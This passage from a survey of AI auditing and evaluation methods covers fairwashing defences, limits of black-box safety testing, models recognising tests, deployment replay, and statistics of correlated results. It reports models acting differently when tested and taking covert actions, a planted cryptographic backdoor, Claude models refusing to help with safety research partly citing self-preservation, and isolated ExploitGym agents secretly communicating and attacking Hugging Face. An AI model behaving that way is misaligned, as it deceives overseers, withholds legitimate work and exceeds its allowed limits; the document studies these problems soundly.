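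The provider has to commit to all 2,000 answers before the auditor reads any, so it cannot tailor its changes to the 400 that count toward the audit. Godinot and colleagues measured a computation time of about a millisecond per query for a 128-kibibyte table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each.

This makes the provider's answers within the candidate set independent of the auditor's choice. But the provider still knows that every candidate belongs to an audit and can alter its answers to all of them. Meta's keyword lists were a similar tactic, since staff who could clean up all the likely searches did not need to know which ones a particular regulator would type. The candidates must also resemble real use, or a provider could treat people fairly only within the set.

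Godinot and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A stronger protocol would run the model on encrypted questions and so need no shared list of candidates. This is currently slow and often requires changes to the model.

### Results on credit, COMPAS and hate-speech data

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets: records of credit-card customers who may default, data from an investigation of COMPAS (a program that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend), and Twitter posts for hate-speech detection. For each protected attribute, they measured the model's gap on the candidate set, set the tolerance at half that gap, and used half the candidates as the audit set. They calculated the number of altered answers from their formulas and entered it into the detection formula, rather than simulating individual audits. The last two columns give the results for 50 verification queries.

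| Data and protected attribute | Gap | Answers altered, known audit set | Answers altered, hidden audit set | Detection, known set | Detection, hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Credit, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18.3% | 32.9% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
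| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The COMPAS results look useful only with many verification queries. With five queries, the detection rate for race is 20.5%, the highest of the seven. The hate-speech audit would almost never catch a cheating provider. Its gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates, so a few changes are enough to hide the gap.

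An auditor could improve those odds by choosing where to put the verification queries. When the provider knows the audit set, the smallest manipulation of the hate-speech results changes seven answers, all among the 1,519 in the smaller group. An auditor who put all 50 verification queries in that group would catch it about 17% of the time instead of 1.5%. A provider that expected this could change about 70 answers in the larger group instead, so the auditor would have to cover both groups.

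Hiding the audit set quadruples the number of altered answers in the table but at most doubles detection. Detection depends on the share of answers altered, which only doubles because the candidate set is twice the size of the audit set. A larger candidate set would increase the number of changes but not, by itself, the share.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Godinot and colleagues conclude that their protocol forces a cheating provider to falsify many more answers. The theorem behind this gives the number as:

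m = (|d| − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

Here d is the gap in the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set, n_min is that group's size in the audit set, and 1 − δ is the provider's desired chance of passing. The extra term, γ, is a safety margin. The gap in a random audit set will differ somewhat from the gap in the candidate set, so a provider that wants to be confident of passing has to bring the candidate-set gap well below the tolerance.

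The proof shows that a provider passes with the desired probability if its candidate-set gap is at most ε − γ, and then counts the changes needed to reach that gap. It does not show that a provider with a larger gap would pass less often than desired, so the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, which may be more than necessary.

The margin is also large. With 200 people in the smaller group and a 95% chance of passing, it is √(2 × ln 80 / 200), or about 0.21. If the tolerance is smaller than that, the target ε − γ is negative, and no provider can reach it because the size of a gap can't be negative. A tolerance of 0.21 would let a lender approve 50% of one group and 29% of the other, which few regulators would accept. An appendix to the paper refines the margin for sampling without replacement, but with 2,000 candidates the refined margin is still about 0.19.

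Godinot and colleagues note that the target is unreachable in some of their experiments, and by the theorem's formula it is unreachable in all seven rows of the table. In these cases they assume that the provider removes the gap completely. This assumption doubles the detection rates, because a provider facing a hidden audit set removes the whole gap and so alters twice the share of answers as one that knows the set and removes only the half of the gap that exceeds the tolerance.

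For race in the COMPAS data, a sensible provider would make fewer than 156 changes. A normal approximation with the largest possible sampling variance suggests that about 94 would give it the 80% chance of passing that the researchers had in mind. An auditor using 50 verification queries would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for a known audit set and the 90% in the table.

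Hiding the audit set still helps the auditor, because the provider can no longer guarantee a pass. In the earlier example, the model approves 50% of one group and 44% of the other. If there are now 2,000 candidates and the auditor secretly audits 400 of them, a provider that changes nothing passes about 40% of the time by luck. Changing ten answers raises that to about half, although the same share of changes (0.5%) guaranteed a pass when the provider knew the audit set. Changing sixty answers would remove the gap, but the provider would still fail about one audit in four. An honest provider with no gap would fail just as often, so 400 queries are too few to enforce a tolerance of 0.05.

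### Checking against a second source

Regulators often query a special audit interface that the platform itself operates. From that interface alone, they cannot tell whether the system is fair or the platform has altered its answers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues propose comparing the interface's answers with what users see, for example on the public website. In the 2024 European Parliament elections, a comparison of this kind revealed discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one.

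The two sources rarely match perfectly, even if the platform is honest. A recruitment platform's audit interface might have a field for gender, while its public form asks only for a name. The auditor must then guess the gender from the name, and some wrong guesses will look like altered answers. If the guess is wrong with probability e and the platform alters a share g of its answers, a comparison shows a mismatch with probability g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e. The auditor accuses the platform only if there are more mismatches than an honest platform would be likely to produce.

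The researchers tested this on census data, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The model gave women positive answers at 24% of the rate for men, while the regulator required at least 80%. To appear compliant, the simulated platform had to change about 32% of women's negative answers to positive ones. The auditor guessed gender correctly for 94.2% of names, used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, and detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

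The formula predicts better detection. In 127 comparisons, it gives about seven mismatches for an honest platform and about 43 for one that alters 32% of its answers, a difference an auditor could hardly miss. Detection may have been lower because the platform altered only women's negative answers, so most comparisons checked answers it had not changed. About 340 comparisons raised detection to nearly 100%, but each query used for a comparison leaves one fewer for measuring unfairness.

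This defence works only if the platform doesn't tailor its public service to the auditor. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their network addresses and behaving like ordinary users. If the platform identifies them anyway, both sources show altered answers and comparing them reveals nothing wrong. The auditor must also estimate its own error rate from independent data, such as a census, because a platform that supplied the figure could exaggerate it until the mismatches looked normal.

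Even if both assumptions held, a second source would not have exposed Meta's clean-up. Meta deleted the advertisements from both the library and its platforms, so the two sources would have matched. Comparing them can reveal a difference between what auditors and users see, but the clean-up created a difference between the advertisements that regulators searched for and all the others.

### Checking against what the auditor knows

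An auditor without a second source may still know the correct answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor holds a private set of inputs with correct labels and accuses the platform if too many of its answers are wrong. A platform that changes its answers to hide a fairness gap usually turns some right answers into wrong ones.

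The threshold has to allow for honest mistakes, and a platform can use that allowance to hide a gap between groups. Suppose an auditor accepts up to 80 errors in 400 answers and the honest model makes 68. The platform can then change 12 correct answers to wrong ones without exceeding the limit. With 200 people in each group, those changes can hide a gap of 0.06, and the platform can hide more if some of its changes happen to correct errors.

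In experiments on celebrity photographs and US employment data, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries, the amount a platform could hide shrank to zero for a model that judged whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Smiles are easy to recognise, so competent models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict threshold. In the other three cases, some unfairness stayed hidden however many queries the auditor sent.

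The defence also depends on keeping the labels secret. If the auditor uses a public dataset, the platform can look up the labels and choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. The condition of no prior exposure therefore applies to the auditor's labels too. Secrecy does not help if the correct labels show no gap between the groups. By the paper's theorem, the chance of detection is then zero, because the changes that make the platform look fair don't take its answers further from the labels.

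Choosing better questions is no substitute for any of this. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that answers honestly during the audit, then switches to another model that gives the same answers on the audited inputs. If the platform's models are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the auditor learns nothing about the other inputs from the audited answers. The paper proves that in that case no method of choosing queries can do better than random sampling.

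*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) assumes that providers cannot recognise an audit, which would make these defences unnecessary. In its design, organisations such as hospitals and employers query a model with their own records, which they expect to look like ordinary traffic, and share only the resulting counts. The provider can still recruit an auditor, however. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones who reported invented counts moved the estimated gap from −0.23 to within the tolerance.

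To prevent this, each honest auditor gives less weight to colleagues whose new reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In the experiments, no clearly unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. However, Biswas and colleagues assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, and a provider that had recruited several could presumably get them to.

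## Models that can tell they are being tested

A provider that wants to alter its answers for an audit must know which questions come from the auditor. A model may be able to work this out from the questions themselves, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. The condition that the model behaves the same way when tested can then fail even if nobody at the company has interfered with the answers.

A model with evaluation awareness may say in its output that it suspects a test, act differently, do both, or do neither. Only acting differently breaks the condition, because it makes an input's score as a probe, s₁(x), differ from its score in ordinary use, s₀(x). Evaluators don't need to correct for awareness that leaves behaviour unchanged.

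### What random test questions can miss

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, calculates how wrong an evaluator can be in the worst case. It considers a model that behaves badly only when an input contains some signal, which occurs in a share e of test questions and a much larger share d of real inputs. The signal need not have anything to do with testing. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contained hardly any snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

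Let L be the difference in average loss between inputs with the signal and inputs without it, where loss is a measure of harm from 0 to 1. An evaluator puts m random test questions to the model and then estimates its average loss in real use. In the worst case, the average error of that estimate is at least:

(dL / 4) × (1 − e)^m

The proof compares a safe model, which ignores the signal, with an unsafe one that answers differently only when the signal appears.

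1. In real use the signal appears in at least a share d of inputs, so the average losses of the two models differ by at least dL.
2. With probability at least (1 − e)^m, none of the m test questions contains the signal. The two models then answer alike, and the evaluator cannot tell which one gave the answers.
3. The evaluator still has to name a figure. Whatever it is, it lies on the wrong side of the midpoint for one of the two models, and is then off by at least dL/2. If either model is equally likely, this happens half the time, so the average error is at least dL/4.
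4. Multiplying this by the probability in step 2 gives the bound. The error on the worse of the two models cannot be smaller than the average over both.

For example, if the signal appears in one test question in 10,000 and in half of real inputs, with L = 1, the bound after 1,000 random questions is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. This bound can be tightened. When the answers are alike, the distances from the evaluator's estimate to the two true values add up to at least dL, so the average error is at least dL/2 and the bound doubles to about 0.23. An evaluator who asked no questions and always guessed 0.25 would be off by 0.25, so the thousand questions improve the estimate very little.

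The evaluator needs about ln(20)/e questions, or 30,000, to have a 95% chance of including the signal at least once. One bad answer among 30,000 would prove that the failure exists, but the estimated failure rate would be 0.003% when the rate in use is 50%.

### What the limit assumes

Red-teamers seldom draw their questions at random. For evaluators who choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, Srivastava's bound is (eL/4)(1 − me), which is only about 0.00002 in the example. The proof must hold for every strategy for choosing questions, so it has to place the signal at random among the possible inputs. A signal placed this way is as rare in real use as it is anywhere else, so an evaluator who misses it has overlooked a failure rate of about 0.0001.

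Such evaluators can make a large error only if inputs in real use often carry a signal that an evaluator cannot construct. Srivastava takes such a signal from cryptography. Each input consists of a message and a code, and the model misbehaves if the code matches the message under a function that nobody can practically reverse without a secret key. In real use, the operator holds the key and attaches a matching code to every message. An evaluator who tries codes at random will practically never find one that matches.

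This version relies on the standard but unproven assumption that such functions exist. It also requires that the evaluator cannot run the function forwards, because anyone who could would pick a code and compute the matching message. The construction is a fair description of a backdoor that an insider plants and operates, but not of a model that has learned during training what test questions look like. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

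The assumption that matters most in practice is that the evaluator has no data from real use. Srivastava also proves that an evaluator who can detect the signal in the model's internal activity can estimate the risk, and concludes that looking inside a model avoids the limit. But that evaluator also receives a sample of real inputs, which the others do not. By Srivastava's formula, estimating the loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 39,000 real inputs, even if the reading of the model's internals is perfect. An evaluator who had real inputs but saw only the model's answers could run the model on them and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses, this would take about 740 inputs for the same precision and confidence, so within this theory it is the real inputs that remove the limit.

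### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has more inputs from real users than most organisations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers use past ChatGPT conversations to estimate how a new model will behave.

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
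2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. For each kind on the list, a model with fixed instructions counts how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

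Replaying real conversations reduces both errors that can make test results differ from behavior in real use. The probes come from roughly the target distribution, so the selection error should be small. The conversations also contain few cues that would let a model recognize a test, because nobody wrote them as one.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's Codex tool, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and every conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore don't cover much of what people do with the models.

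### Three measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues used three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read a finished transcript and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Second, a monitoring model searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was being tested. The third measure was metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

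The researchers applied these measures to real conversations, replayed conversations, and two groups of handcrafted tests. The alignment tests check for scheming (secretly working against the user's aims) or cheating on tasks. The capability tests consist of problems in mathematics, programming and research.

| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector judges the transcript to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% |
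| Model says it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% | none found |
| Model reasons about how it is overseen | 0.12% | 62–76% | 0.84% or more |

Every rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The detector relied largely on obvious features of the handcrafted tests, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

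These results show that replayed conversations don't look like tests. But the detector judged transcripts one at a time and looked for tests in general, so a model might still be able to tell a replayed conversation from a real one. A harder check is to show a judge the real continuation of a conversation next to a simulated one and ask which is real.

Williams and colleagues did this with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Such sessions are difficult to replay because the model runs commands on files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. So another model simulated the results of the commands. At first, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a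 copy of the code from that date, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, although a different judge might still find a clue that this one missed.

### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that nothing would change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model.

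For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They improved the simulation after the model's release, but fixed the new forecasts before anyone on the team saw the results. One hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall (p = 0.66). They were also more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results.

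The forecasts were more useful when rates changed between models. Among harmful-content rates that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Replay also predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport the results of its tools more often than GPT-5.2, which did so in 65 of every 100,000 replies. It forecast a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

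Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the mix of inputs were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. This difference is the change in behaviour, s₁ − s₀, averaged over real inputs. To isolate the effect of a change in what users ask, they also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the older conversations with its simulated replies to its own conversations. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would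 have been a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, which they have since removed, between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software behind ChatGPT. If so, the model behaved differently in the test for reasons unrelated to awareness. An evaluator who checked only for suspicious remarks would have missed this.

Replay also tends to miss rare failures. If something goes wrong once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. If a new model comes with a new tool, the old conversations contain no examples of that tool being used. A signal that depends on the tool then never appears in the test, and Srivastava's limit applies again however many conversations the evaluator replays.

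Evaluators outside the company can do something similar with public data. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 published with the participants' consent. The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, which is somewhat better than chance.

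### Realistic settings and suspicious tasks

Researchers cannot study some behaviour by replaying ordinary conversations, because the occasion for it seldom or never arises in them. The UK AI Security Institute wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had to invent situations where this could happen, with another model playing the user and supplying the results of the assistant's commands.

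A model could recognise an invented situation from the task itself or from the setting, meaning how the user and the tools behave. To separate the two, the researchers took logs of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They had a model summarise each session as a task and staged the same tasks in their simulator. If a model can tell a real session from its staged version, it must be relying on the setting, because the task is the same.

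Three Claude models read pairs of transcripts and had to say which came from a test. Two did worse than chance, and the third, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. This suggests the simulated setting was fairly convincing. Accuracy far below 50% would have suggested otherwise, because a model that reliably gives the wrong answer has noticed a difference. But all three models could pick out the sabotage scenarios, often citing the unusually high stakes.

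Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, but they argue that it does no harm if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. This is a good argument, and it shows again that awareness alone does not violate the condition. However, they also thought that models were probably not yet doing most of these high-stakes tasks, in which case there was no real use to compare the tests with.

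None of the four models the researchers tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-5, committed any sabotage that a human reviewer could confirm. The researchers point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, which these tests would not reveal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help with safety research, for instance because they thought a model's self-preservation was worth keeping.

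The staff then saw the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text for the study because the text described the test scenarios. It also refused to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use, until a researcher explained the purpose. These are only two anecdotes, but they are the right kind of evidence because they concern the same behaviour inside and outside a test.

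The simulator can also affect how much awareness is measured. When a model voices suspicion, the simulator may return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Counting only the final attempt tends to exclude the conversations with the most suspicion, which violates the condition of accounted-for selection. Souly and colleagues therefore define separate measures for the final attempt, any attempt, and the average over all attempts.

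### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment. OpenAI had trained models not to scheme, which reduced the number of covert actions they took in tests. But the trained models also showed more awareness of their situation, so they might have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

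The experimenters therefore intervened on the reasoning itself. Covert actions became more common when they suppressed reasoning about being tested and less common when they introduced it. Because the experimenters set the level of awareness themselves, this result is much stronger than a correlation, and it shows that at least part of the measured improvement depended on the models' awareness. As Vishwarupe and colleagues note, it does not give the rate of covert actions in real use, which differs from a test in many ways besides the model's suspicions.

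The evidence is more mixed for smaller models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 downloadable models, first measuring whether each could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

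Much of this ability depended on the format of the prompts. On a set of prompts where both test questions and ordinary requests could be written in exam or casual style, the best score fell to 0.622. The score of one of Google's Gemma models fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it treated nearly every exam-style prompt as a test.

They then put 200 harmful requests to 35 models with various added remarks. Saying that a grader would assess the response reduced the average share of requests that the models complied with from 18.0% to 13.2%, and saying that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. If the models complied less because they believed they were being tested, the second remark should have raised the share. A simpler explanation is that any reminder of consequences makes these models more cautious.

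The result also depends on how the answers are scored. Of the 140 changes, 21 were statistically significant when a language model judged the answers, but only one was when the researchers counted certain keywords in the same answers.

Nayan and colleagues also intervened inside one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found a direction in its internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, and pushed the activity along it while the model responded to harmful requests. Pushing towards "test" made the requests succeed more often, by up to 7.5 percentage points, and pushing towards "real use" made them succeed less often. Random pushes of the same size had no such effect, so the direction does influence behaviour, but the effect is the opposite of the one in the OpenAI and Apollo experiment. An evaluator who knows that a model is aware of a test therefore still doesn't know whether the result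 is too good or too bad.

The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness is several loosely related things. They compared six measures across about 35 models, and only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation. That correlation was strong, at −0.79. The models that were best at recognising tests changed their answers least when the framing of a harmful request changed. With about 35 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed moderate relationships.

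### Why silence is weak evidence

Evaluators often search a model's answers and reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding few doesn't show that the model can't recognize a test. In the capability tests of GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues found no statement by the model that it was being tested. Yet when they gave the transcripts to another copy of the model and asked, it identified at least 98.9% of them as tests.

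A model that can answer when asked whether it is being tested may never have considered the question unprompted, so the detector's figure does not show what GPT-5.2 was thinking during the tests. A transcript with no mention of testing does not show this either. Suppose a model notices 90% of tests and mentions it in 2% of those cases. If an evaluator reads a transcript with no such remark, the chance that the model noticed falls only from 90% to 89.8%.

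Evaluators sometimes can't see the text in which a model would mention being tested. Souly and colleagues recorded no unprompted mention of testing by GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning, and it wrote little else while using tools. They could read the Claude models' reasoning, and how often those models mentioned testing did not match how well they could recognize it. With reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%, but Opus was slightly better at telling tests from real use when asked to.

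Models' internal activity also suggests that they can recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic converted a model's internal activity into text and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions that asked models whether they were under a developer's oversight, one Gemma model's accuracy fell to 34%, but a simple classifier applied to its internal activity could still distinguish the two kinds of question almost perfectly.

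Training may make the problem worse. If it rewards models for not mentioning tests, whether deliberately or as a side effect, they may stop mentioning tests but still recognize them. Williams and colleagues found about two statements of awareness per 100,000 real replies for GPT-5.4, down from about ten for GPT-5.2. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the newer model suspected fewer tests or wrote about its suspicions less often.

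A model's remark that it may be in a test does not prove that it is behaving differently. Souly and colleagues observed that a model often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as though the situation were real.

### Comparing behaviour in tests and in use

An evaluator has to compare behaviour directly to find out whether the condition holds. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a procedure for this, and an outside auditor can carry out most of it with only query access to the model.

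1. The auditor collects inputs from real use, or imitates them as closely as possible, and matches each with a test input that sets the same task.
2. People and models who don't know where the inputs came from try to sort them into tests and real use. The auditor lists the features that gave the tests away.
3. The auditor runs the same version of the model on both sets and scores the answers by the same rule. The failure rate in the test minus the failure rate in use is what Vishwarupe and colleagues call the Evaluation Differential.
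4. The auditor removes the telltale features one at a time and repeats the comparison, to see which of them affect the model's behaviour.

Failure rates in testing and in use must stay separate. One model might fail in every test and never in use, while another fails half the time in both. If an auditor pools equal numbers of test and real inputs, both models have a failure rate of 50%. Vishwarupe and colleagues use this example to prove that an auditor cannot tell the two models apart from a pooled score, however many runs it includes.

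To measure how large a difference the procedure would produce by chance, Nayan and colleagues ran 120 harmless prompts under different labels without changing the text. The largest difference for any model was 0.83 percentage points, or one prompt in 120.

Evaluators need to check both whether a classifier can tell test inputs from real ones and whether the model behaves differently on them. If the best possible classifier can pick the test out of a pair with probability a, the failure rates in tests and in use can differ by at most 2a − 1. At 62% accuracy, that allows a difference of 24 percentage points. Even 51% allows two points, or 2,000 failures per 100,000 replies, and every kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4 occurred fewer than 350 times per 100,000. Rare behaviour could therefore still differ substantially between tests and use when a classifier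 does hardly better than chance. The bound also depends on the best possible classifier, and an evaluator has only the best one that somebody has tried.

If the classifier succeeds but the failure rates match, the model could tell the inputs apart, but this had no measurable effect on how often it failed, so the condition holds for that kind of failure. If the rates differ and the classifier fails, the auditor should first suspect a problem with the simulation or the scoring, as with calculator hacking.

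The comparison requires many more inputs when failures are rare. An auditor needs about 280 inputs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a failure rate of 1% in tests and 5% in use. If the rates are 10 and 20 per 100,000, the auditor needs about 235,000 of each kind, which few auditors outside a large AI company could collect.

Some tests, possibly including the sabotage scenarios, have no counterpart from real use. For these, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that the auditor report how the model behaved in the test and draw no conclusion about how it behaves in real use.

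## Runs that were meant to be isolated: the ExploitGym evaluation

An auditor comparing two failure rates over hundreds of thousands of inputs assumes no interference between runs, so that each run supplies separate evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation in which this assumption failed on an unusual scale.

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 computer-security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a known flaw in a real program and must develop it into a working attack on a test copy (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures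 what AI agents can do, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Some agents with the same task formed teams. METR judged that groups also reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, but it had to rely heavily on one of the models involved to analyse the records. The cooperation grew into an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site.

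### What a success rate measures when runs communicate

Evaluators run the same task many times because a single attempt may succeed or fail by luck. If every agent works alone, the share of successful runs estimates an agent's chance of solving the task, and more runs make the estimate more precise.

Suppose an agent working alone has a 2% chance of solving a task, and the evaluator starts 50 runs. If the agents are isolated, one will succeed on average. But suppose the first agent to succeed tells the others how, and they all succeed too. The chance that at least one of the 50 finds the solution by itself is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The evaluator will therefore record a success rate of 100% in about 64% of such experiments and 0% in the rest, which averages to 64% instead of 2%.

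More runs make this worse. With 200 communicating agents, the average recorded rate rises to 98%. The evaluator is now estimating a different quantity, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls pass@k. Pass@k is a legitimate measure, but an evaluator who wants it can calculate it from isolated runs. The recorded results also look far more certain than they are, because all 50 runs agree and the usual standard error is therefore zero, whether the recorded rate is 0% or 100%.

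Real communication is more complicated than this example. If agents combine partial results, a group can solve a task that none of its members would solve alone. Communication can also bias the recorded success rate downward. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Such a run is more likely to fail than an isolated one, while the runs that benefit from it may be more likely to succeed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the recorded rate is an upper limit on how often one agent would succeed alone.

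Deleting the runs that communicated does not solve the problem, because it removes mostly failures rather than a random selection. Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible, since some flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more useful. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports the benchmark creators' estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard set-up. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat, and so came across one another, usually had impossible tasks.

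For example, suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks 50 times each. If 35 tasks are impossible and agents solve each of the other 65 in 20% of runs, the overall success rate is 13%. If agents communicated in 1,000 of the runs on impossible tasks and the evaluator deletes those runs, the rate rises to 16.25%. Deleting them removes the interference but violates the condition of accounted-for selection.

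Communication between runs is not always an error. If people will deploy the agents in groups that can exchange messages, the evaluator needs to know how often a group succeeds. Each group then counts as one run, however many agents it contains.

Interference can also be much milder than this. Anthropic noticed that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials. In another case, search agents unintentionally create pages on shopping sites.

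### Groups of related questions

Even perfectly isolated runs can provide less information than their number suggests, because test questions often come in groups. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. It treats the groups as a random draw from a larger population of possible groups:

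SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions and s̄ is the mean score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. A product in the sum is positive when both scores are above the mean or both are below it. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the positive products add up and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

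Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM has school math problems, each in ten languages. The standard errors below are in points on a 100-point scale. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
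|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

On DROP, the ordinary formula makes the score look three times as precise as it is. The correction hardly matters on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage and apparently little correlation between them.

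When all groups are the same size, the loss has a simpler form. Let n now be the number of scores in each group, r the correlation between two scores from the same group, and σ² the variance of a single score. The total of one group's scores has a variance of nσ² from the individual scores plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Together these make nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)r], so the variance of the overall mean is larger than for independent scores by the factor:

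design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r

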